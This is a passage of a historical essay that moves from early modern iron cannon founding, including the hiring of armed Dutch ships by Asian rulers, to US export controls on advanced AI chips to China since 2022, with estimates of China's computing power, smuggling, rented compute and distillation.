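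By the 1730s British merchants were also importing large amounts of Swedish bar iron, and the Navy Board thought the best grade, from the Dannemora district, essential for anchors.

### Spain, France and the Carron guns

Spain had good iron ore in the Basque country and ruled the southern Netherlands, beside Liège, but it had great difficulty finding people to make and fire its guns. It imported cannon for its fleets from British and French firms, and many of its naval gunners were German, Flemish, Italian or Dutch. In the decades after De Geer went to Sweden, Spain, Russia and France all hired technicians from the Low Countries to set up foundries for iron guns.

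Hiring technicians did not bring quick results everywhere. French founders could not make iron guns for 24- and 36-pound balls, which big warships needed, until the 1690s. Spain eventually succeeded, and in 1793 all but 25 of its navy's nearly 10,000 guns were cast iron.

Even Britain had trouble when its founders changed fuel. *British Gunfounding after the Weald* describes how some makers turned from charcoal to coke during and after the Seven Years' War. The Carron Company in Scotland had modern furnaces and plenty of iron, but could not yet make dependable guns. Its guns burst so often that the government withdrew them from service. Coke usually puts more sulfur into iron than charcoal does, which may have been part of the problem.

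The Weald made almost all of Britain's cannon until the 1750s, but it largely gave up the trade after a change in how guns were made. In 1774 Anthony Bacon, acting for the ironmaster John Wilkinson, proposed casting guns solid and boring them out. Tests showed that these guns were better, and the Ordnance Board, which bought guns for the army and navy, insisted on them from then on. Making them required expensive boring mills, which the Wealden ironmasters apparently would not pay for.

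The new method did not guarantee good guns either. In the 1790s a firm called Gordon and Stanley, which probably represented one of Wilkinson's own works, had so many guns fail proof that it left the business. Carron did better the second time. Cole's *Gunpowder Manufacturers and the Office of Ordnance, 1793–1815* names Carron and Walkers of Rotherham as the two main suppliers of iron guns during the wars with France.

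By then Britain had only a handful of iron cannon makers. The state was making about 70 percent of the powder its forces needed by the end of the wars, but it never made iron guns. Cole notes that it was sometimes easy for so few suppliers to combine against the government. The government's one strong protection was that it paid nothing for a gun that failed proof.

A change in technique did more lasting harm to the furnaces of the Weald, which were never attacked, than Russian troops did to the De Geer family's ironworks in Sweden. In July 1719 the troops destroyed most of the works at Leufsta, near Dannemora, within a few hours, and leveled those at Åkerby. The family rebuilt, and the two works together made 675 tons of bar iron in 1722 and 1,200 tons a year by the end of the decade.

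### Swivel guns in Beijing and iron founders in Macau

Chinese founders had been casting iron for roughly two thousand years when Levett made his first gun. They also copied European guns quickly. Ming forces first fought the Portuguese in 1521, and by 1523 workshops in Beijing were making copies of Portuguese swivel guns, according to Cossart. These *folangji*, or "Frankish" guns, were light and fired balls of less than a pound.

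Europeans in Asia also hired local founders. In 1623 the Portuguese at Macau contracted two Chinese masters to make cast-iron cannon. Portugal had also been buying iron guns from English merchants for its ships to India, and the masters at Macau gave it a source that English officials could not interfere with. Chinese craftsmen who had worked in the foundries of Macau and Spanish Manila became so valuable that the Chinese government tried to hire them back, sometimes successfully.

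China took longer to acquire heavy guns. The Ming got cannon and gunners from Macau in the 1620s, and in the 1640s they employed a German Jesuit, Adam Schall, to cast heavy artillery in Beijing. Their Manchu enemies, who founded the Qing dynasty, were casting their own large European-style cannon by the 1630s.

Both sides could therefore make heavy guns for use on land but did not put them on their ships. The largest guns on Ming warships in the 1590s were *folangji*. A Chinese military treatise of the 1560s warned that a gun firing balls of about five pounds would rip a war junk open and sink it. European ships commonly carried guns firing balls from that weight to more than 30 pounds. Chinese admirals lacked hulls strong enough to carry such guns and crews who could fight with them. Korean warships, by contrast, had good cannon in the 1590s, and in the seventeenth century the sultan of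 Oman had ships with enough heavy guns to threaten most European vessels.

Asian rulers who wanted European cannon could usually buy them. In the first half of the seventeenth century, the sultan of Makassar, on the island of Sulawesi, required every European ship wanting to trade there to supply heavy guns. English, Danish and Portuguese cannon stood on the city's walls, and local shipowners could buy others in the market. In India, the European companies sold naval guns to local merchants until about the 1720s, when the trade came under tighter regulation.

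Those rules did not keep guns from Mysore. When the British took its capital, Seringapatam, in 1799, they found about 1,500 cannon. Most came from Britain, France, Spain and Holland, either sold from private ships or smuggled in by the companies' own agents. Mysore could also cast its own. A Mysore fort that fell the same year had no saltpeter in store, and if it was typical, Mysore had far more trouble with powder than with cannon.

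### Hiring the ship instead of making the gun

Cossart argues that many Asian rulers with weak navies were making a sensible economic choice, although historians have often treated this weakness as a failure to keep up with Europe. He points out that European states rarely made all their own weapons either. More than half the ships in the Spanish Armada of 1588 were merchant vessels that royal officials had requisitioned, and Venice hired armed Dutch merchantmen in the seventeenth century.

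His argument depends on how cheap European ships had become. By one estimate, the tonnage of Europe's merchant fleet grew seventeenfold between 1500 and 1780, mostly for trade within Europe and across the Atlantic. That trade paid for the foundries, the shipyards and the training of crews. The armed ships came to Asia to trade, and a ruler could hire them for a campaign and pay with trading rights, instead of spending years learning to build, arm and sail such ships. Even the VOC found it cheaper to send ships out from the Netherlands than to build them at Batavia, its base on Java.

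Cossart thinks this also explains why Asian states adopted European guns more fully on land. No one could ship a large European army to China and feed it on the way, so rulers who wanted musketeers and siege guns had to develop their own.

The Mughals had almost no navy, and under an agreement of 1624 the English company had to assist ships from the port of Surat. When pirates became a serious danger in the Red Sea late in the century, the Dutch, English and French companies had to escort Indian merchant ships. In return the Mughals tolerated Europeans who made Indian merchants buy passes and threatened ships without them. Cossart, following an earlier historian, considers this a reasonable concession for an empire with little interest in the sea.

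Nader Shah, who ruled Persia from 1736 and largely controlled it before that, both hired English ships and bought several to start a navy. In 1735 the Ottomans beat his new fleet near Basra with the help of two English company ships they had seized along with their crews. In 1740 his Arab sailors mutinied and killed their admiral. Cossart reasonably uses the mutiny to show how hard it was to create a navy from scratch. The battle near Basra also shows a danger in relying on foreign ships, because an enemy could seize them too.

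### The Dutch squadron of 1663

Cossart's main example is a battle off Amoy (now Xiamen), on the coast of Fujian. The Qing emperor wanted to drive out the Zheng, a family of merchant warlords still loyal to the fallen Ming. Each side had hundreds of junks, and at first the Zheng were winning. But fifteen VOC ships were fighting for the Qing, and on the second day, when they could use their guns properly, they broke up the Zheng fleet and drove it off. The Dutch admiral, an Italian observer and the Qing commander all thought that the Dutch squadron could have taken on the whole Zheng fleet alone.

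The squadron was small by European standards. The VOC's ships were armed merchant vessels that usually carried up to 40 guns each, so it had perhaps 600 guns at most. Two years later, the Dutch state lost a battle against the English to which it had sent 4,869 guns.

The Qing paid very little for this help. The VOC mainly hoped for legal access to trade with China, which was then closed to foreign merchants. Hiring was clearly the better choice for that campaign, because the Qing would have needed new ships, new crews and years of practice to match this firepower themselves, all for a war against one family.

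The terms were unusually good, however, because the Dutch had their own quarrel with the Zheng, who had just taken Taiwan from them. The Qing could not have counted on such terms against an enemy the VOC did not care about, and they could not have hired the VOC at all if their enemy had been the VOC.

The Zheng are harder for Cossart to explain. In the 1630s their leader, Zheng Zhilong, had built a squadron of European-style ships with cannon, and the Dutch burned it at anchor in a surprise attack. Cossart says the family did not try again because no threat justified the expense, but the Dutch had just proved to be such a threat. His general rule is that rulers who could not hire European ships built their own, as Oman did. The Zheng could not hire the VOC, yet they did not rebuild, and this left them weaker when Dutch guns beat them at Amoy thirty years after the surprise attack.

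The Qing had hired the Dutch, but in 1683 they defeated the Zheng and took Taiwan with their own fleet. They had still done nothing to close the gap with European warships. Cossart accepts that hiring had a long-term drawback, since the money and experience went to shipyards and foundries in Europe. In the nineteenth century Britain and France sent specialized navies to fight Asian states directly, and rulers could no longer counter them by hiring a few armed merchant ships.

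## Advanced chips: export controls on China since 2022

In October 2022, the United States began restricting Chinese AI companies' access to advanced chips, the processors, with their fast memory, that developers use to train and run the most capable AI models. Companies that could not legally buy the best American chips could still rent time on them in other countries. The Qing emperor had similarly used foreign equipment in 1663, when he beat an enemy's fleet with the help of Dutch ships that his own yards could not have built. Smugglers also brought some chips into China, and Huawei and others made their own. China has far less computing power than the United States, but its best public models are only some months behind.

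### Why AI takes so many chips

A language model is a huge set of numbers. To train one, developers feed it text, compare its predictions with what comes next, and adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this over trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The usual estimate is about six arithmetic operations per token for every number the model uses to process that token.

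DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published unusually detailed figures for a model it trained in 2024. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives 14.8 trillion tokens of training text and 37 billion parameters used for each token. Multiplying these two figures together and then by six gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Training took 2.8 million chip-hours, or more than 300 years on a single chip. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips and finished in about two months.

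Running a model also takes chips, because generating each token requires more arithmetic. *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that in 2025 OpenAI used about half its chips for research and half to serve around a billion users. OpenAI's total grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025.

An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia launched in 2022. Researchers calculate a chip's H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. The measure ignores memory and the links between chips, so it can overstate the performance of a chip that spends much of its time waiting for data.

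### Who makes the chips

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips. AMD, Google and Amazon design others, and Huawei is the best-known Chinese designer. The American designers order most of their chips from TSMC in Taiwan, which prints the circuits onto silicon with machines from ASML, a Dutch company. This printing, called lithography, uses light, and shorter wavelengths can draw finer circuits. The most advanced factories rely on machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML sells them.

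A processor that cannot get data quickly sits idle. AI chips therefore carry high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. Almost all of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

Most of these factories are outside the United States, but nearly all of them use American software and machinery. The US government therefore claims authority over many foreign-made chips, and can tell TSMC which Chinese orders to refuse. It has also had to persuade the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict their companies' exports of chipmaking machines.

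### The rules since October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes one aim as strangling the Chinese AI and supercomputing industries. American officials did not think they could target China's military alone, because Chinese policy deliberately ties it to commercial industry.

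Nvidia could design around the first limits. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* finds that officials put too much weight on the speed of the links between chips and underestimated what a developer could do with large numbers of weaker chips. Nvidia soon offered China the H800, an H100 with slower links, and DeepSeek trained V3 on it. A second rule in October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), tightened the limits and ended those sales. From that November, exporters also needed a licence to supply Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026), the bureau had to confirm this in May 2026 because a later change of policy had left it in doubt.

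In December 2024 the US also restricted high-bandwidth memory. It added 140 companies to its list of restricted buyers and offered exemptions to countries such as Japan and the Netherlands if they adopted similar controls, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere. In April the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weaker chip designed to stay within the existing limits, and in May it announced that it would not enforce the Biden rule. It let H20 sales resume about three months after stopping them, as Becher describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

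The next reversal concerned the H200, a stronger chip from Nvidia's Hopper generation. Until January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security refused licences to sell it to China by default. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed this to a case-by-case decision. In July the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that exports had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

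By then the Chinese government was also limiting the trade. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reports that the first deliveries under Chinese import licences went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company apparently had American permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips.

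### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could legally use chips they were barred from buying, as long as the chips stayed outside China. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes operators who filled data centers in Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing time to Chinese technology companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access a path of least resistance for buyers trying to evade the controls.

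Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) summarizes a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and restricts remote access to advanced chips. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data center in the world that they know will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. They also need one to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the user is an American company that qualifies for an exemption. Data centers already serving Chinese customers on that scale have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

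"Significant" means more than 12 million units of processing performance. A chip's processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. A customer just below the limit could still repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3 in about five months, although the leading models of 2026 take much more computing power to train.

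American officials disagreed about the rule, which shows that agreeing to withhold a good can be hard within one government as well as among rival sellers. The Commerce Department normally writes its own chip rules, but in its press release it attributed this one to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official quoted by TechSpot, took this as proof that Commerce had resisted to the end. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already accused Commerce of holding up action for months.

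Congress may soon write some of these controls into law. On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, agreed to attach three bills to the annual defense bill. They would do the following, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, for at least 18 months.
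- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or stock checks for advanced chips shipped abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, giving allied governments 150 days to bring their own rules into line.

Beijing denounced the bills as a threat to global supply chains when lawmakers first moved to combine them in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The House had passed a separate bill in January to give the Commerce Department clear power over remote access. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that many people saw a gap in the department's existing powers, which could matter if someone challenges the November rule in court.

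Tracking might not work as well as its supporters hope. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version a House committee passed in March would let officials choose "periodic" inspections, which give owners time to move chips before the inspector arrives. That version also allows up to a year before the requirement starts. Rehman acknowledges having no legal training, but the objection to periodic inspections is a good one.

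### How much computing power China has

Nobody outside the Chinese government has a full count, and the government may not have one either. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million.

The world had more than 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, so China's share was about 13 percent. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that five American companies owned 71 percent of the computing power it tracked at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

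| Computing power | H100-equivalents | Source |
|---|---|---|
| World, January 2026 | Over 15 million | The Decoder |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 1.7 million | Epoch AI |
| China, end of 2025 | About 2 million | Implied by Epoch AI |
| China, including rented Western computing | 2.7 to 2.8 million | ChinaTalk |

One American company had nearly as much computing power as all of China. Without the smuggled chips, China would have had about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, fewer than OpenAI had.

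ChinaTalk reached its lower figure by adding up chip shipments, smuggling reports, Chinese production and likely use of Western cloud services, and its higher one by estimating how much computing Chinese AI needs. The two analysts did not share their numbers until both had finished. The close match is encouraging but could be luck, and the second analyst admits that both estimates may be wrong.

Rented compute is the most uncertain part. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates it at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The high figure is an upper limit and seems very unlikely, since Chinese customers would have to be using more than half of the roughly 16 million that the main American cloud providers hold. Adding the low figure to Epoch AI's 2 million gives almost exactly ChinaTalk's total.

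Trade records offer some independent evidence of smuggling. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference of about $3.2 billion consistent with chip smuggling. The gap is not proof, because trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until 2026, acknowledged to senators in December that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

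### What China can make for itself

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, and SMIC, a Shanghai company, makes most of them. In September 2023, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometer processor made by SMIC. The processor surprised American officials because it was well beyond the 14- to 16-nanometer level at which the controls were supposed to hold China. SMIC does not have extreme ultraviolet machines, but it can get similar detail from older ones by printing each layer several times, although this takes longer and spoils more chips.

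In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. He was defending the controls, so he had reason to give a low number. Even if Huawei made twice that many and each chip matched an H100, its output for the year would have been well below the middle estimate of what smugglers had brought into China by then.

Memory may be a tighter limit than processors. Samori Touré's smiths could copy a French rifle, but he needed factory-made cartridges to fire it. Similarly, Huawei can design a processor but needs high-bandwidth memory to supply it with data. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, found in November that no Chinese company was yet making this memory in volume. Huawei was shipping chips with what it called its own memory but had not named the manufacturer. The memory may have come from old stock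 or from a Chinese factory that wanted to avoid attention.

Chinese chips are nonetheless taking over the home market. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports this figure as a forecast by analysts, who expect Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese designer, to gain most. The number of chips China can make matters more than their share of the market, because two governments are closing that market to imports. The share of homemade chips rises whenever imports fall, even if Chinese factories make no more than before. The 90 percent also seems to leave out smuggled and rented chips.

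### More efficient training and open models

A developer with too few chips can try to get more out of each one. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which saves most of the arithmetic. Its engineers also reworked the software to reduce the time chips sat idle waiting for data from one another, which helped make up for the H800's slower links. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments.

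DeepSeek's methods saved computing power but didn't close the gap in chips. DeepSeek published them, so American developers with many more chips could use them too. If both sides become twice as efficient, the side with seven times as many chips still has seven times the useful computing power.

DeepSeek and several other Chinese companies also release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. A company that starts from such a model avoids most of the cost of training its own. A country short of chips gets more out of those it has because its companies don't have to repeat the same work. Companies elsewhere, including in the United States, get the same benefit.

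### Distillation

Distillation is training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. These answers can include worked solutions to hard problems, which are more useful for training than most text on the internet. The stronger model's owner has already paid for the computing power used to train it, and usually runs it on its own chips to produce the answers. Choe Museon got the saltpeter method for Korea in a similar way, by questioning a Chinese merchant who knew it.

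On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). Distillation is common and not itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from using US AI models to train its own. Reuters (2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, quotes an unnamed US official as saying that Washington considers this practice the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended it as standard practice.

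The official had a motive to stress distillation, because it suggests that the chip controls are working and that China is catching up by other means. People close to Chinese companies had the opposite motive. DeepSeek's published engineering shows that at least some of the progress is its own. Chinese models have followed American ones closely without passing them, which is consistent with both distillation and a shortage of chips.

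Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. The anonymous website *US vs China*, citing Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, reports a gap of 2.7 percentage points between the two countries' best models, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023. The old and new figures may come from different tests, so the fall is less certain than the small gap today. Both comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, and test scores do not reflect that a company with more chips can run more copies for more customers.

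### Do the controls buy time?

Supporters of the controls can point to China's small share of the world's computing power and to a 2024 statement by Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. On this view, a lead of even a few months is worth having if AI is improving quickly, and leaks are a reason to enforce the rules better. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that selling China H200s gives it high-end chips it would not otherwise have, which helps it build better models.

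Critics answer that the controls have given Chinese chipmakers a large group of customers with no better choice, which they could not have won for themselves. Huang has argued for years that Nvidia should stay in the Chinese market to keep Chinese rivals from taking it over. Cheap Indian saltpeter had similarly discouraged most of the German states from making their own.

Unlike the German states, China has limited imports of the H200 even when the US allowed them, much as Spain kept out cheap foreign saltpeter to protect its own producers. China had also been spending heavily on its chip industry for years before 2022. Both facts weaken the argument that American sales would have stopped China from developing its own chips, though the controls probably made Chinese buyers more willing to put up with domestic ones.

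Rhodium Group's *All In*, written about the October 2023 rules, describes them as a bet that time and innovation would favor the United States even as China tried to replace American technology. Three years later, the bet is doing fairly well on hardware. China still lacks enough processors and memory, and it got a large part of its computing power by smuggling and renting. The bet is doing less well on models, since Chinese companies have stayed close behind American ones with far fewer chips. The effect of the controls is also hard to measure, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would be if China had been able to buy every chip it wanted.

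### The Cold War precedent

From 1950 to 1994 the United States and its allies coordinated export controls on the Soviet bloc through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Its members made decisions unanimously, and each enforced them on its own companies. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan secretly sold the Soviet Union milling machines for making quieter submarine propellers, with control equipment from Kongsberg, a Norwegian firm. By the time the sale became public in 1987, the Soviet Union already had the equipment it needed to make the propellers.

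Skeptics of the chip controls can cite this case, since a single company broke an agreement among more than a dozen countries. The MATCH Act's deadline for allies is meant to address the same weakness. ASML still expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so the Dutch have a good deal to lose by agreeing.

The Soviet computer industry is a better precedent for supporters of the controls. From the late 1960s it copied IBM's System/360 and later American machines. The copies worked, but by the time Soviet factories could make them in quantity, IBM and its competitors were selling better computers. The Soviet Union fell further behind even though it had captured, bought or stolen a great deal of Western equipment.

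It is not clear how much of that CoCom caused. Soviet factories had little competition and few demanding customers, and might have fallen behind anyway. China has competition, demanding customers and the world's largest electronics industry, so it should be able to replace foreign technology faster than the Soviet Union could.

### Chips compared with saltpeter and founding skill

Advanced chips are much easier to control at the source than saltpeter was, because only a few factories make them, whereas thousands of households made saltpeter in Bihar alone. Saltpeter was the same compound in 1500 and in 1850, so a country that learned to make it well at home, as France did, had caught up permanently. Chips improve every year, so a Chinese factory that masters the chip of 2022 has something useful but still trails its American rivals.

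Chips last for years, like cannon, so a single smuggled shipment stays useful long after it arrives. A stockpile of chips isn't used up the way gunpowder is, but it loses value as other people buy more. If a company had matched OpenAI's 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 and then lost access to new chips, all of its chips might still run two years later, but it would have only 6 percent as much computing power as OpenAI.

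Chipmaking resembles cannon casting in that examining the finished product, whether a chip or a captured gun, teaches little about how to make it. A chip takes hundreds of steps, and hiring people who know them helps. Reuters reported in December 2025 that former ASML engineers had helped build a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine in Shenzhen. It generated the required light but had not yet made working chips, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for doing so. Skilled migrants and Dutch money were enough to start Sweden's cannon foundries, but a lithography machine needs mirrors, lasers and other parts that only a few specialist firms can make. China therefore has to reproduce many trades at once.

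In *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2021), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe argue that an asset is strategic when it is important and private buyers and sellers ignore some of its effects on rivalry between nations. Those effects can come from the risk that a supplier cuts it off, from early leads that are hard to overcome, or from benefits that spread through the whole economy. Saltpeter was strategic mainly because suppliers could cut it off, while chips are strategic for all three reasons, which helps explain why the US gives up sales to keep them from China and why China pays for worse ones.

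Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms because governments can detect it, count it and keep people from using it, and because it comes from a small number of suppliers. The point about suppliers has held up well, but the others look weaker given what happened from 2024 to 2026. Chinese companies still used chips located outside China. The highest estimate of smuggled chips is more than five times the lowest, and the highest estimate of rented computing power is thirteen times the lowest.

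A trained model is much harder to control than a chip. Anyone who obtains the model's weights can copy them onto ordinary disks in a few hours, but running the model for many people still takes many advanced chips. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its 1.7 million H100-equivalents to serve its users. A Chinese company that copied an equally demanding model and served as many people would have needed about 850,000 H100-equivalents, more than two fifths of all the computing power in China.
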